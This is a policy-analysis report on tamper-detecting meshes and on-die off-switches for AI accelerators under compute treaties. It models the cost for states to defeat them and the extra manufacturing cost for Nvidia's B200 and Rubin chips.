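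Filtering a supply of more than a thousand amperes is much harder than filtering the supply of a small security module. It would be easier to keep the signing keys in a small guarantee processor with its own filtered supply. Harrison and colleagues also recommend changing keys often and using long-lived keys rarely, because many of these attacks need recordings of thousands of operations.

Firmware flaws have done more harm to high-end security modules than physical attacks have. *Tamper Resistance* reports that the known attacks on such modules exploited logical flaws. In 2019, for example, two researchers found a programming error in one manufacturer's module that let them install their own firmware and read out all its secrets. An accelerator has several processors running proprietary firmware, often from different suppliers. If the guarantees depend on a processor whose firmware is flawed,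 an attacker could bypass them on every chip of that model without opening a package.

A mesh also cannot detect changes made before the factory arms it. If someone adds a circuit or weakens a connection during manufacture, the monitor's first measurement will record the altered package as normal. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers this kind of supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on finished chips, because one hidden change can affect a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne add that a state helping to design the enclosure could deliberately leave it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack.

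To guard against tampering during manufacture, inspectors could scan a random sample of finished chips in detail and compare the scans with a published design. Any sample will include a change made to every unit, although the inspectors still have to recognise it. If only a few packages are different, the sample has to be large, and someone should watch the factory arm the meshes.

### How strong are the best enclosures?

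The best sealed modules have a good public record. Ross Anderson and his students attacked the IBM 4758 from 2000 to 2005, and *Tamper Resistance* says that they never found a way to attack its hardware. They did find commands that made the module's banking software leak keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any.

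They nevertheless think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. This is a judgement rather than a finding, but there are good reasons to share it. A government that breaks a security module has a strong incentive to keep that secret, so the lack of publicly known breaks is weak evidence that governments can't do it. Makers also keep their designs secret, which limits what independent researchers can test. Laboratory equipment has also become easier to obtain. *Tamper Resistance* reports that anyone can rent an ion-beam workstation, which can cut and rebuild wiring on a chip, for about $100 an hour.

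The record of Level 4 modules is also weak evidence of how well a new kind of mesh would work. *Tamper Resistance* describes a huge gap between Levels 3 and 4, with Level 3 devices often easy for experts to attack, so a slightly worse mesh could be much less secure. The 4758 has a continuous sheet around it and thick resin on top, whereas an accelerator package is thin and hot, with seams and thousands of openings. Expecting the first package mesh to match the best modules would be optimistic.

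### Tamper evidence as the standard for treaties

Ansari argues that a treaty doesn't need hardware that no state can open. Against companies and well-funded private groups, the protection should make cheating more expensive than complying. Against states, it should leave evidence that an inspector can find later. Ansari compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material through records, seals, cameras and inspections, and does not try to make theft physically impossible.

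Random inspection makes this standard more practical. Suppose a state has tampered with 10,000 of its 100,000 accelerators. An inspector who checks 50 of them at random has a 99.5 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the state has tampered with only 100, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and the inspector would have to check about 3,000 accelerators to raise it to 95 per cent.

Tamper evidence is therefore much better at exposing a large secret training cluster than the theft of a few signing keys. Giving every accelerator its own key limits the damage from such a theft, because each stolen key can sign for only one chip.

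The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every altered chip and can choose from the whole fleet. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could report a few altered devices as lost. A rebuilt package might also look untouched, so a feature that is hard to reproduce would help. Immler and colleagues suggest comparing the visible mix of particles in the resin around their cover. An accelerator's moulding compound could serve the same purpose if inspectors photographed it at the factory.

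Ansari's standard is convincing for a state that wants to stay in the treaty, but it offers no protection once a state decides to leave. The mesh then has to make the chips so hard to free that the state gains little computing power by leaving.

### What would it cost to free thousands of chips?

Immler and colleagues write that "there will always be some attack possible" and that the only question is how much effort it takes. Part of the effort goes into designing an attack, and the rest into repeating it on each device. A simple model separates the two:

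Cost per freed chip = F/n + (m + pV)/(1 − p)

F is the cost of developing the attack, n is the number of chips freed, m is the cost of the work in each attempt, p is the chance that an attempt destroys the chip, and V is the chip's value. An attacker needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average to free one chip. Each attempt costs m in work and an average of pV in destroyed hardware.

The table uses illustrative inputs, not estimates for any real accelerator or mesh: F = $10 million, n = 10,000, m = $1,000 and V = $30,000.

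| Chance that an attempt destroys the chip (p) | Chips needed to free 10,000 | Cost per freed chip | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $2,000 | $20 million |
| 0.2 | 12,500 | $9,750 | $97.5 million |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | $33,000 | $330 million |
| 0.8 | 50,000 | $126,000 | $1.26 billion |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | $281,000 | $2.81 billion |

The chance of destruction, p, matters far more than the other inputs. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 adds about $116,000 to the cost of each freed chip. Making the attack ten times as expensive to develop adds only $9,000 per chip, because the attacker spreads that cost over 10,000 chips.

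The main adversary in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) is a secret project with around $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. With the inputs above, such a project would run out of money if p were higher than about 0.76.

By contrast, an attacker who needs only one chip, for example to steal the secrets stored in it, would spend about $10 million whether p is 0.2 or 0.8, nearly all of it on development. A mesh protects a single secret mainly by making the attack difficult to invent, rather than by making it expensive to repeat, as it does for a fleet.

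The model also helps explain a disagreement about whether states could attack many chips. Ansari thinks physical attacks do not scale, and that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable actors. Petrie and Aarne think a state that found a weakness in the hardware could set up a systematic process for disabling the protection on many accelerators. Ansari's view can be relied on only if p stays high after the attacker has practised.

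A state with 100,000 accelerators could easily afford that practice. Destroying 1,000 of them would cost $30 million, or $3,000 for each of the 10,000 chips it later freed. If practice then lowered p from 0.8 to 0.2, the state would save more than $1.1 billion. Varied layouts and independent sensors are valuable because they make a lucky success harder to repeat reliably.

The model leaves out time, equipment and the chance of being caught. At p = 0.8, freeing 10,000 chips takes 50,000 attempts. If each attempt occupied a workstation for a day, finishing within a year would take about 137 workstations, and such an operation would be hard to hide from foreign intelligence services. A firmware attack has none of these limits. It needs almost no work per chip and destroys no chips, so the cost per chip would be close to F/n, or $1,000.

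### Why erasing keys is not enough

The high costs in the table depend on failed attempts destroying the accelerator. If the alarm only erases keys, an attacker who can get the chip running again with leaked firmware frees a chip on every attempt, even when the alarm goes off. Apart from the cost of obtaining the firmware, the cost per freed chip is then F/n + m, or $2,000, at every value of p.

Key erasure works better if the attacker needs the keys. A state that wants its altered chips to keep signing false reports has to get past the mesh without triggering it. A failed attempt erases the keys, so the chip can still compute but can no longer prove that it follows the rules. If this made the chip worth $10,000 less to the state, each successfully altered chip would cost $46,000 at p = 0.8. That may deter a state from cheating secretly, but it would not deter one that had openly left the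 treaty and no longer needed the signatures.

A mesh meant to limit what a state can compute after leaving a treaty should therefore permanently disable the chip. The damage has to be widespread, because an attacker could repair the chip if only one replaceable part were destroyed. Antifuses spread through the compute dies would do this better than damage at a single point. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk, also argues that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than key erasure, but its tests had mixed results and the method faces serious safety and legal hurdles.

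The timing of the response also affects p. If the attacker works on an unpowered package with no stored energy inside, the alarm can't destroy anything then. The chip could check the mesh when it next starts and disable itself if the mesh is damaged, but by then the attacker may have altered the circuit that does the check. A battery or other stored energy would solve this problem. So would requiring the compute dies to have a key derived from the intact mesh before they can run, provided that the key unlocks something unique to each chip that leaked data can't replace.

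### A larger enclosure around the package

An enclosure around the whole circuit board would protect against some attacks that a package mesh misses. The voltage converters and clock circuits would be inside it, so an attacker could no longer reach the chip's own power and clock pins directly. The enclosure would also have room for more shielding and larger power filters. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a larger enclosure would make it harder to get tools close to a protected chip, and recommend using both the enclosure and the package mesh.

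With two layers, an attacker has to get through both without triggering either. Suppose each layer disables the chip in half of all attempts, independently of the other. A quarter of attempts then succeed, so p is 0.75. With the same illustrative inputs, the cost per freed chip rises from $33,000 for one layer to $95,000 for two, even without counting the extra work of getting through the second layer.

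Petrie and Aarne point out that if a large enclosure is the only protection, breaking into it once gives access to every accelerator inside. Freeing 10,000 accelerators in sealed racks of 72 would take 139 successful break-ins instead of 10,000. The attacker could spend much more time and care on each one, which would probably lower the chance of failure. A larger enclosure also has more surface in which a flaw might go unnoticed.

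### Off-switches spread through the die

To protect the chip without having to detect tampering, Petrie proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the compute die. Each one performs a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right at a junction, and stops when its allowance runs out.

The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. To increase it, the block sends a newly generated random number to an authority, such as a regulator, which signs a licence for that number. The block then checks the signature. An old licence won't work because the number is new each time. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

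An attacker needs only one good way past a mesh, but to unlock this chip they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. If that took 5,000 separate edits, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, only about 0.7 per cent of chips would survive them all. Chipmakers often sell accelerators with a few faulty sections switched off, so some damage may be tolerable and the true figure could be higher. The calculation also assumes that the blocks have no flaw in common, which is why Petrie suggests using several different designs on the same chip.

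Ansari is sceptical of such small blocks because they are exposed across the whole die, and 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against voltage disturbances and power analysis. An enclosure lets designers concentrate on one strong boundary. Blocks three times as large would still take up only about 1.5 per cent of an H100, so the objection about size is not decisive. Power analysis is also less of a threat to the main design, because each block stores only a public key and has no secret to leak. Disturbing the blocks through the power supply is a more serious concern, which Petrie addresses by having them make their checks at different, random times.

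The off-switches would make up for one important weakness of a mesh. They treat everything outside the block as untrusted, so a flaw in the accelerator's other firmware should not unlock the chip. But they control only whether the chip runs. They don't hide the traffic between the compute dies and the HBM, protect the keys in a guarantee processor or show an inspector that someone has opened the package. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could also issue licences for every chip that accepts it.

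The two approaches therefore work well together, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the defences against physical tampering with the blocks. If a chip had both, breaking through the mesh would expose the memory traffic but would not by itself let the chip run without a licence. Adding the blocks would require a new die design, which takes manufacturers years to develop, but so would a mesh that disables the chip through antifuses in the compute dies.

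## What would a mesh add to the cost of each package?

No accelerator on sale is publicly known to have a mesh in its package, so there is no market price to start from. For Nvidia's B200, a mesh would add roughly $300 per package in a middle case, with estimates ranging from about $90 to $1,100. The middle figure is nearly 5 per cent of the B200's manufacturing cost and less than 1 per cent of its selling price. Much of the uncertainty is about how many finished packages the manufacturer would have to discard because of mesh faults.

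### What an accelerator costs to make

Most of the figures below come from *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, in which the research group Epoch AI estimated the chip's production cost from public reports and analysts' figures. The memory figure is 192 GB multiplied by Epoch AI's central price of $15 per GB, and the last row is what remains of the total after subtracting the other costs.

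| Part of the B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and HBM lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Compute dies | $900 | 14% |
| Substrate, circuit board and final assembly | $500 | 8% |

The B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000, or about $35,000. Epoch AI doesn't give a separate price for the substrate, so the $200 used for it in the middle case is an assumption.

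Rubin's memory costs far more. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the HBM in each Rubin GPU at about $4,900. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) reports that the price of a 36 GB stack may rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027, which would bring the eight stacks in a Rubin to $10,400. Adding assumed figures of $1,300 for the dies, $1,400 for packaging, $1,300 for failed packages and $600 for everything else to that $10,400 gives a production cost of about $15,000. Nvidia plans to charge about $55,000 for each Rubin GPU, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*.

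### Why it matters when a defect comes to light

If the manufacturer finds a broken mesh line before assembly, it loses only the substrate. If it finds the break after assembly, it also loses the dies and memory, assuming, as Epoch AI does, that they can't be recovered from a failed package. It doesn't lose the board components, which are added only after the package passes its final test.

| When the defect comes to light | What is lost | Value | Cost per good package if 1% fail |
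|---|---|---|---|
| Before assembly | Substrate with its mesh | about $320 | $3 |
| At the final package test | Substrate, dies, HBM and packaging work | about $6,000 | $60 |
| In a data centre | A new accelerator | about $35,000 | $350 |

The manufacturer should therefore test every mesh before attaching anything to the substrate. Complete breaks and short circuits are easy to find, because a tester can measure each line from its two ends. A nearly broken line is much harder to find, so it could pass the test and then break when the package heats up.

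Ordinary wiring has this problem too. Semiconductor Engineering reports that standard optical and electrical tests often miss subtle defects in substrates, and that manufacturers are starting to use machine learning to find them in detailed images. Inspecting each mesh layer as soon as it is made would help, but a mesh near the bottom of the substrate is in one of the last layers the manufacturer adds, after it has spent most of the money for that substrate.

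### The cost of six more layers

A two-layer mesh adds six layers to the substrate, including those that keep it flat. A substrate that would otherwise have 18 layers therefore takes a third more work to make.

They also mean more rejects. Onto Innovation, which makes inspection equipment, points out that a defect in any layer can spoil a substrate, because the manufacturer builds each layer on the one before. In *Server Specification Upgrade* (2023), TrendForce expected the average yield of server substrates, the share that are usable, to fall from 60–70 per cent to 40–50 per cent as the substrates became larger and gained layers.

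If the yield is 60 per cent for 18 layers and every layer is equally likely to fail, each layer succeeds about 97.2 per cent of the time, and all six extra layers succeed 84 per cent of the time. With a third more work and 16 per cent fewer good substrates, the cost rises from $200 to about $316.

### How finer lines lower the yield

If defects fall at random, the chance that a mesh has none that break or bridge its lines is

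Y = exp(−D·A)

where D is the number of such killing defects per unit of area and A is the total area of mesh. Two layers covering an 80 mm square have an area of 128 cm². If there is one killing defect for every 2,500 cm², an assumed figure for 15 µm lines, D is 0.0004 per cm² and the yield is 95 per cent.

Finer lines raise D because smaller specks of dirt can break them. As with drilled holes, a speck at least 3w across always breaks a line of width w, and one narrower than w never does. For a speck of diameter x between those limits, the chance of a break is (x − w)/(2w).

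Small specks are also much more common than large ones. Suppose that the density of specks of diameter x is k/x³, where k depends on how clean the process is. Adding up the breaks from specks of every size gives

D = k/(9w²) + k/(18w²) = k/(6w²)

The first term covers specks between w and 3w across, and the second covers larger ones. Specks of stray metal that bridge the gaps follow the same rule. Halving the line width therefore makes fatal defects four times as common.

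| Line and space | Killing defects per cm² | Yield of two mesh layers | Cost of lost substrates per good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/30 µm | 0.0001 | 98.7% | $4 |
| 15/15 µm | 0.0004 | 95.0% | $17 |
| 10/10 µm | 0.0009 | 89.1% | $39 |
| 5/5 µm | 0.0036 | 63.1% | $185 |
| 2/2 µm | 0.0225 | 5.6% | $5,300 |

The table assumes equally clean production at every line width. A factory making 2 µm lines would use a much cleaner process, so its yield would be far higher than 5.6 per cent. But the cleaner process would cost more, and a package mesh doesn't need lines that fine.

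A manufacturer could save some faulty substrates by running lines from different zones side by side. If one zone has a break, the monitor can ignore that zone and rely on the lines on either side. The detectable hole diameter along the dead line then rises from 3w to 5w. For 15 µm lines, 5w is 75 µm, which is still within the 100 µm target. If each zone instead covered its own patch of the package, ignoring one would leave that whole patch unprotected.

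### The top, the sides, the monitor and the tests

Manufacturers could make the top mesh on the same wafers as the rest of the package. Epoch AI estimates that processing a packaging wafer of the type used for the B200 costs $17,000, and about 16 interposers of 50 × 60 mm fit on one wafer. If the mesh adds 5 per cent to the processing cost, it adds about $53 to each package.

Two rows of bond wires around the sides would take about 7,400 wires. At an assumed 0.3 cents each, including machine time, they would cost $22. Wire failures could cost more. If one wire in a million failed during assembly, about 0.7 per cent of packages would fail, adding more than $40 to the cost of each good one. The middle case assumes that all mesh faults together ruin 1 per cent of assembled packages.

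At Epoch AI's prices, the B200's compute dies cost about 56 cents per square millimetre, so even a 5 mm² monitor circuit would cost less than $3. An allowance of $10 would cover a small companion die and some stored energy. Testing the mesh for ten minutes, including at different temperatures, would cost $20 if a tester costs $2 a minute to run.

### The cost of false alarms

If the tamper response permanently disables the accelerator, a false alarm costs the owner whatever the accelerator was still worth. If a B200 loses its value evenly over four years and false alarms are equally likely throughout, each one destroys $17,500 of value on average. At a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, false alarms disable 0.4 per cent of accelerators over four years, which adds $70 to the expected cost of each accelerator.

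At that rate, 100 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000 would die each year, and replacing them at full price would cost $3.5 million. These failures would hardly affect how often training stops, because a cluster of 100,000 would already have about 20,000 interruptions a year at the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 run. But the manufacturer would have to keep the false-alarm rate this low. At 1 per cent a year, the expected cost is $700 per accelerator, more than twice the middle estimate for making the mesh.

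Many false alarms could also happen at once. A cooling failure might overheat 10,000 accelerators in the same building, and if their monitors classified the heat as an attack, the owner could lose up to $350 million of hardware in a few minutes. A low average false-alarm rate in normal use would not rule this out, so the manufacturer would have to test the mesh under such conditions too.

False alarms cost much less if the mesh triggers the weaker response, which only erases keys. The accelerator still works, and the manufacturer could inspect it and install new keys. If that costs $500, including shipping, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a year adds only $2 per accelerator.

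### Low, middle and high estimates

The cost of each item for a B200 depends on the assumptions in the second column.

| Item | Assumptions (low / middle / high) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six extra substrate layers | Original substrate costs $100 / $200 / $300, with a yield of 70 / 60 / 40% | $50 | $116 | $243 |
| Substrates lost to mesh defects | 0.0001 / 0.0004 / 0.002 killing defects per cm² | $2 | $17 | $158 |
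| Top mesh | 2 / 5 / 15% of the packaging wafer price | $21 | $53 | $159 |
| Side fence | 1 / 2 / 3 rows, at 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 cents per wire | $7 | $22 | $56 |
| Monitor circuit | Allowance for silicon and stored energy | $1 | $10 | $30 |
| Testing | 2 / 10 / 60 minutes at $2 a minute | $4 | $20 | $120 |
| Packages lost after assembly | 0.1 / 1 / 5% of packages | $6 | $61 | $316 |
| **Production total** | | **$91** | **$299** | **$1,082** |
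| False alarms over four years | 0.01 / 0.1 / 1% a year | $7 | $70 | $700 |
| **Total with false alarms** | | **$98** | **$369** | **$1,782** |

The assumptions are unlikely to all be at their lowest values or all at their highest, so the true cost is probably well inside this range. The substrate layers are the largest item in the middle case, but packages lost after assembly are the largest production cost in the high case.

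With the same assumptions, the production total for Rubin is $100, $385 or $1,534. Nearly all of the increase comes from losing more expensive memory in failed packages. False alarms would add $11, $110 or $1,100.

| Share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, of production cost ($6,400) | 1.4% | 4.7% | 17% |
| B200, of selling price ($35,000) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| B200, of selling price, with false alarms | 0.3% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
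| Rubin, of production cost ($15,000) | 0.7% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Rubin, of selling price ($55,000) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Rubin, of selling price, with false alarms | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4.8% |

Further increases in memory prices would not raise the mesh's share of the production cost. TrendForce reports that the research firm Bernstein forecasts a price of $53 per GB by 2027, which would bring the cost of a Rubin's memory to about $15,300. Each failed package would then waste more money, but the mesh's other costs would stay the same and the package as a whole would cost much more.

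### Would buyers accept the cost?

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers could accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. In the middle case, the mesh's cost as a share of the selling price meets the strictest of these limits for both accelerators, even with false alarms. In the high case, it is just within the 5 per cent limit for Rubin and just over it for the B200.

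This assumes that Nvidia would raise its price only by the cost of the mesh. The B200's selling price is more than five times its production cost. If Nvidia raised the price in proportion to the production cost, the middle case would add 4.7 per cent, or about $1,600, to the price. That would be acceptable only under regulation or with high-level support. A government that required the mesh might therefore need to watch what manufacturers charged for it.

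On the other hand, Petrie and Aarne aim to avoid a significant increase in the total cost of a data centre, and accelerators are only part of that. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs will cost about $7.8 million, or $108,000 per GPU. Including the cost of false alarms, the mesh would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of the rack in the middle case and 2.4 per cent in the high case. The limits also have to cover the rest of a flexHEG system, such as the guarantee processor, so the mesh can use only part of them.

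### Shortages of substrates and memory

The estimate assumes that a manufacturer can buy more substrates and memory at current prices, which may not be possible for several years. *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that supplies of the substrates used in accelerators will remain tight through 2028. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies have already reserved capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan further expansion for 2029 and 2030.

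In the middle case, each good substrate takes about 66 per cent more factory work, counting rejects. A factory already running at full capacity would therefore make 40 per cent fewer accelerator substrates. Accelerator makers could instead outbid other customers for capacity. Counterpoint Research says an advanced AI chip uses roughly ten times as much substrate material as a PC chip, so each mesh would use as much of it as six or seven PC chips.

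Prices are already rising. Counterpoint expected increases of 3 to 5 per cent a quarter in the first half of 2026, and Mujtaba, in *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%*, reports a rise of up to 30 per cent. A 30 per cent rise would add $95 to a $316 substrate.

The glass cloth in the substrate's core is also scarce. Nittobo, a Japanese supplier, plans to expand its capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). Mesh layers use insulating film rather than this cloth, but every rejected substrate wastes a core. In the middle case, the manufacturer would need about a quarter more cores to produce the same number of good substrates.

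Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 97 per cent of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025. Han (2026) reports in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that long-term agreements cover a growing share of memory production. If Nvidia cannot buy replacement memory, each failed package is a lost sale worth $35,000 rather than a $6,000 production loss. Losing 1 per cent of packages would then cost about $350 for each good one, and the middle estimate for the B200 would nearly double to $590.

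### Redesign and qualification

The development cost per accelerator depends heavily on how many accelerators carry the mesh. Suppose the redesign costs $200 million. Epoch AI's B200 estimate assumes Nvidia will ship 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell GPUs. The redesign would add $40 to each unit if the cost were spread over 5 million. If only 100,000 accelerators made for a treaty had the mesh, it would add $2,000 to each, more than everything else in the high case. Putting the mesh in every accelerator would therefore be much cheaper per unit than making a special version.

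A delay could cost the manufacturer far more than development. If a generation of 5 million GPUs sells over two years at $35,000 each, three months of sales are worth about $22 billion. Meshes for all 5 million would cost $1.5 billion in the middle case. The manufacturer would lose less than the full $22 billion because it would keep selling its previous generation during the delay, but it would still have a strong reason to wait for a planned redesign before adding a mesh.

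Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major changes to Nvidia's designs take about three years from design to release. They hoped flexHEG systems would be deployed at scale by 2027. They estimate one to four years for all leading designs, so manufacturers that started in December 2026 would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030.

A new packaging method can also lower yields at first. Early Blackwell packages had low yields, which Nvidia had fixed by late 2024 with a change to the chip's masks, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's central cost figures imply a yield of about 79 per cent for B200 packages. If a mesh temporarily lowered this to 65 per cent, the lowest yield in Epoch AI's model, the extra dies and memory lost would add about $1,000 to the cost of each good package.

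Showing that false alarms are rare requires a large trial. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent a year, the manufacturer would need to run about 3,000 accelerators for a year without a single false alarm, or about 30,000 for a rate below 0.01 per cent. The accelerators could do paid work in an ordinary data centre during the trial, with the monitor recording alarms but unable to disable anything. The trial would therefore cost little in hardware, but it would add a year to the schedule.

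### Lost repairs

Manufacturers already discard failed packages, so a mesh would prevent few repairs inside them. But it could interfere with repairs to the circuit board. Removing an accelerator from the board requires heating its solder to well over 200 °C, which might trigger an armed monitor's tamper response. If this ruined 1 per cent of accelerators that the manufacturer could otherwise have reused, it would add about $64 to the cost of each B200.

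Engineers also cut open failed packages to find out what went wrong. They could still do this with a mesh, but if cutting it set off a response that damaged circuits throughout the die, the evidence might be destroyed. The manufacturer would need a secure way to switch off the response first, and an attacker would want to steal that method.

Arming the mesh only after the accelerator is on its board and has passed its tests would avoid many of these losses. But the package would then be unprotected between the two factories, so inspectors would have to watch the board assembly and the shipment as well.
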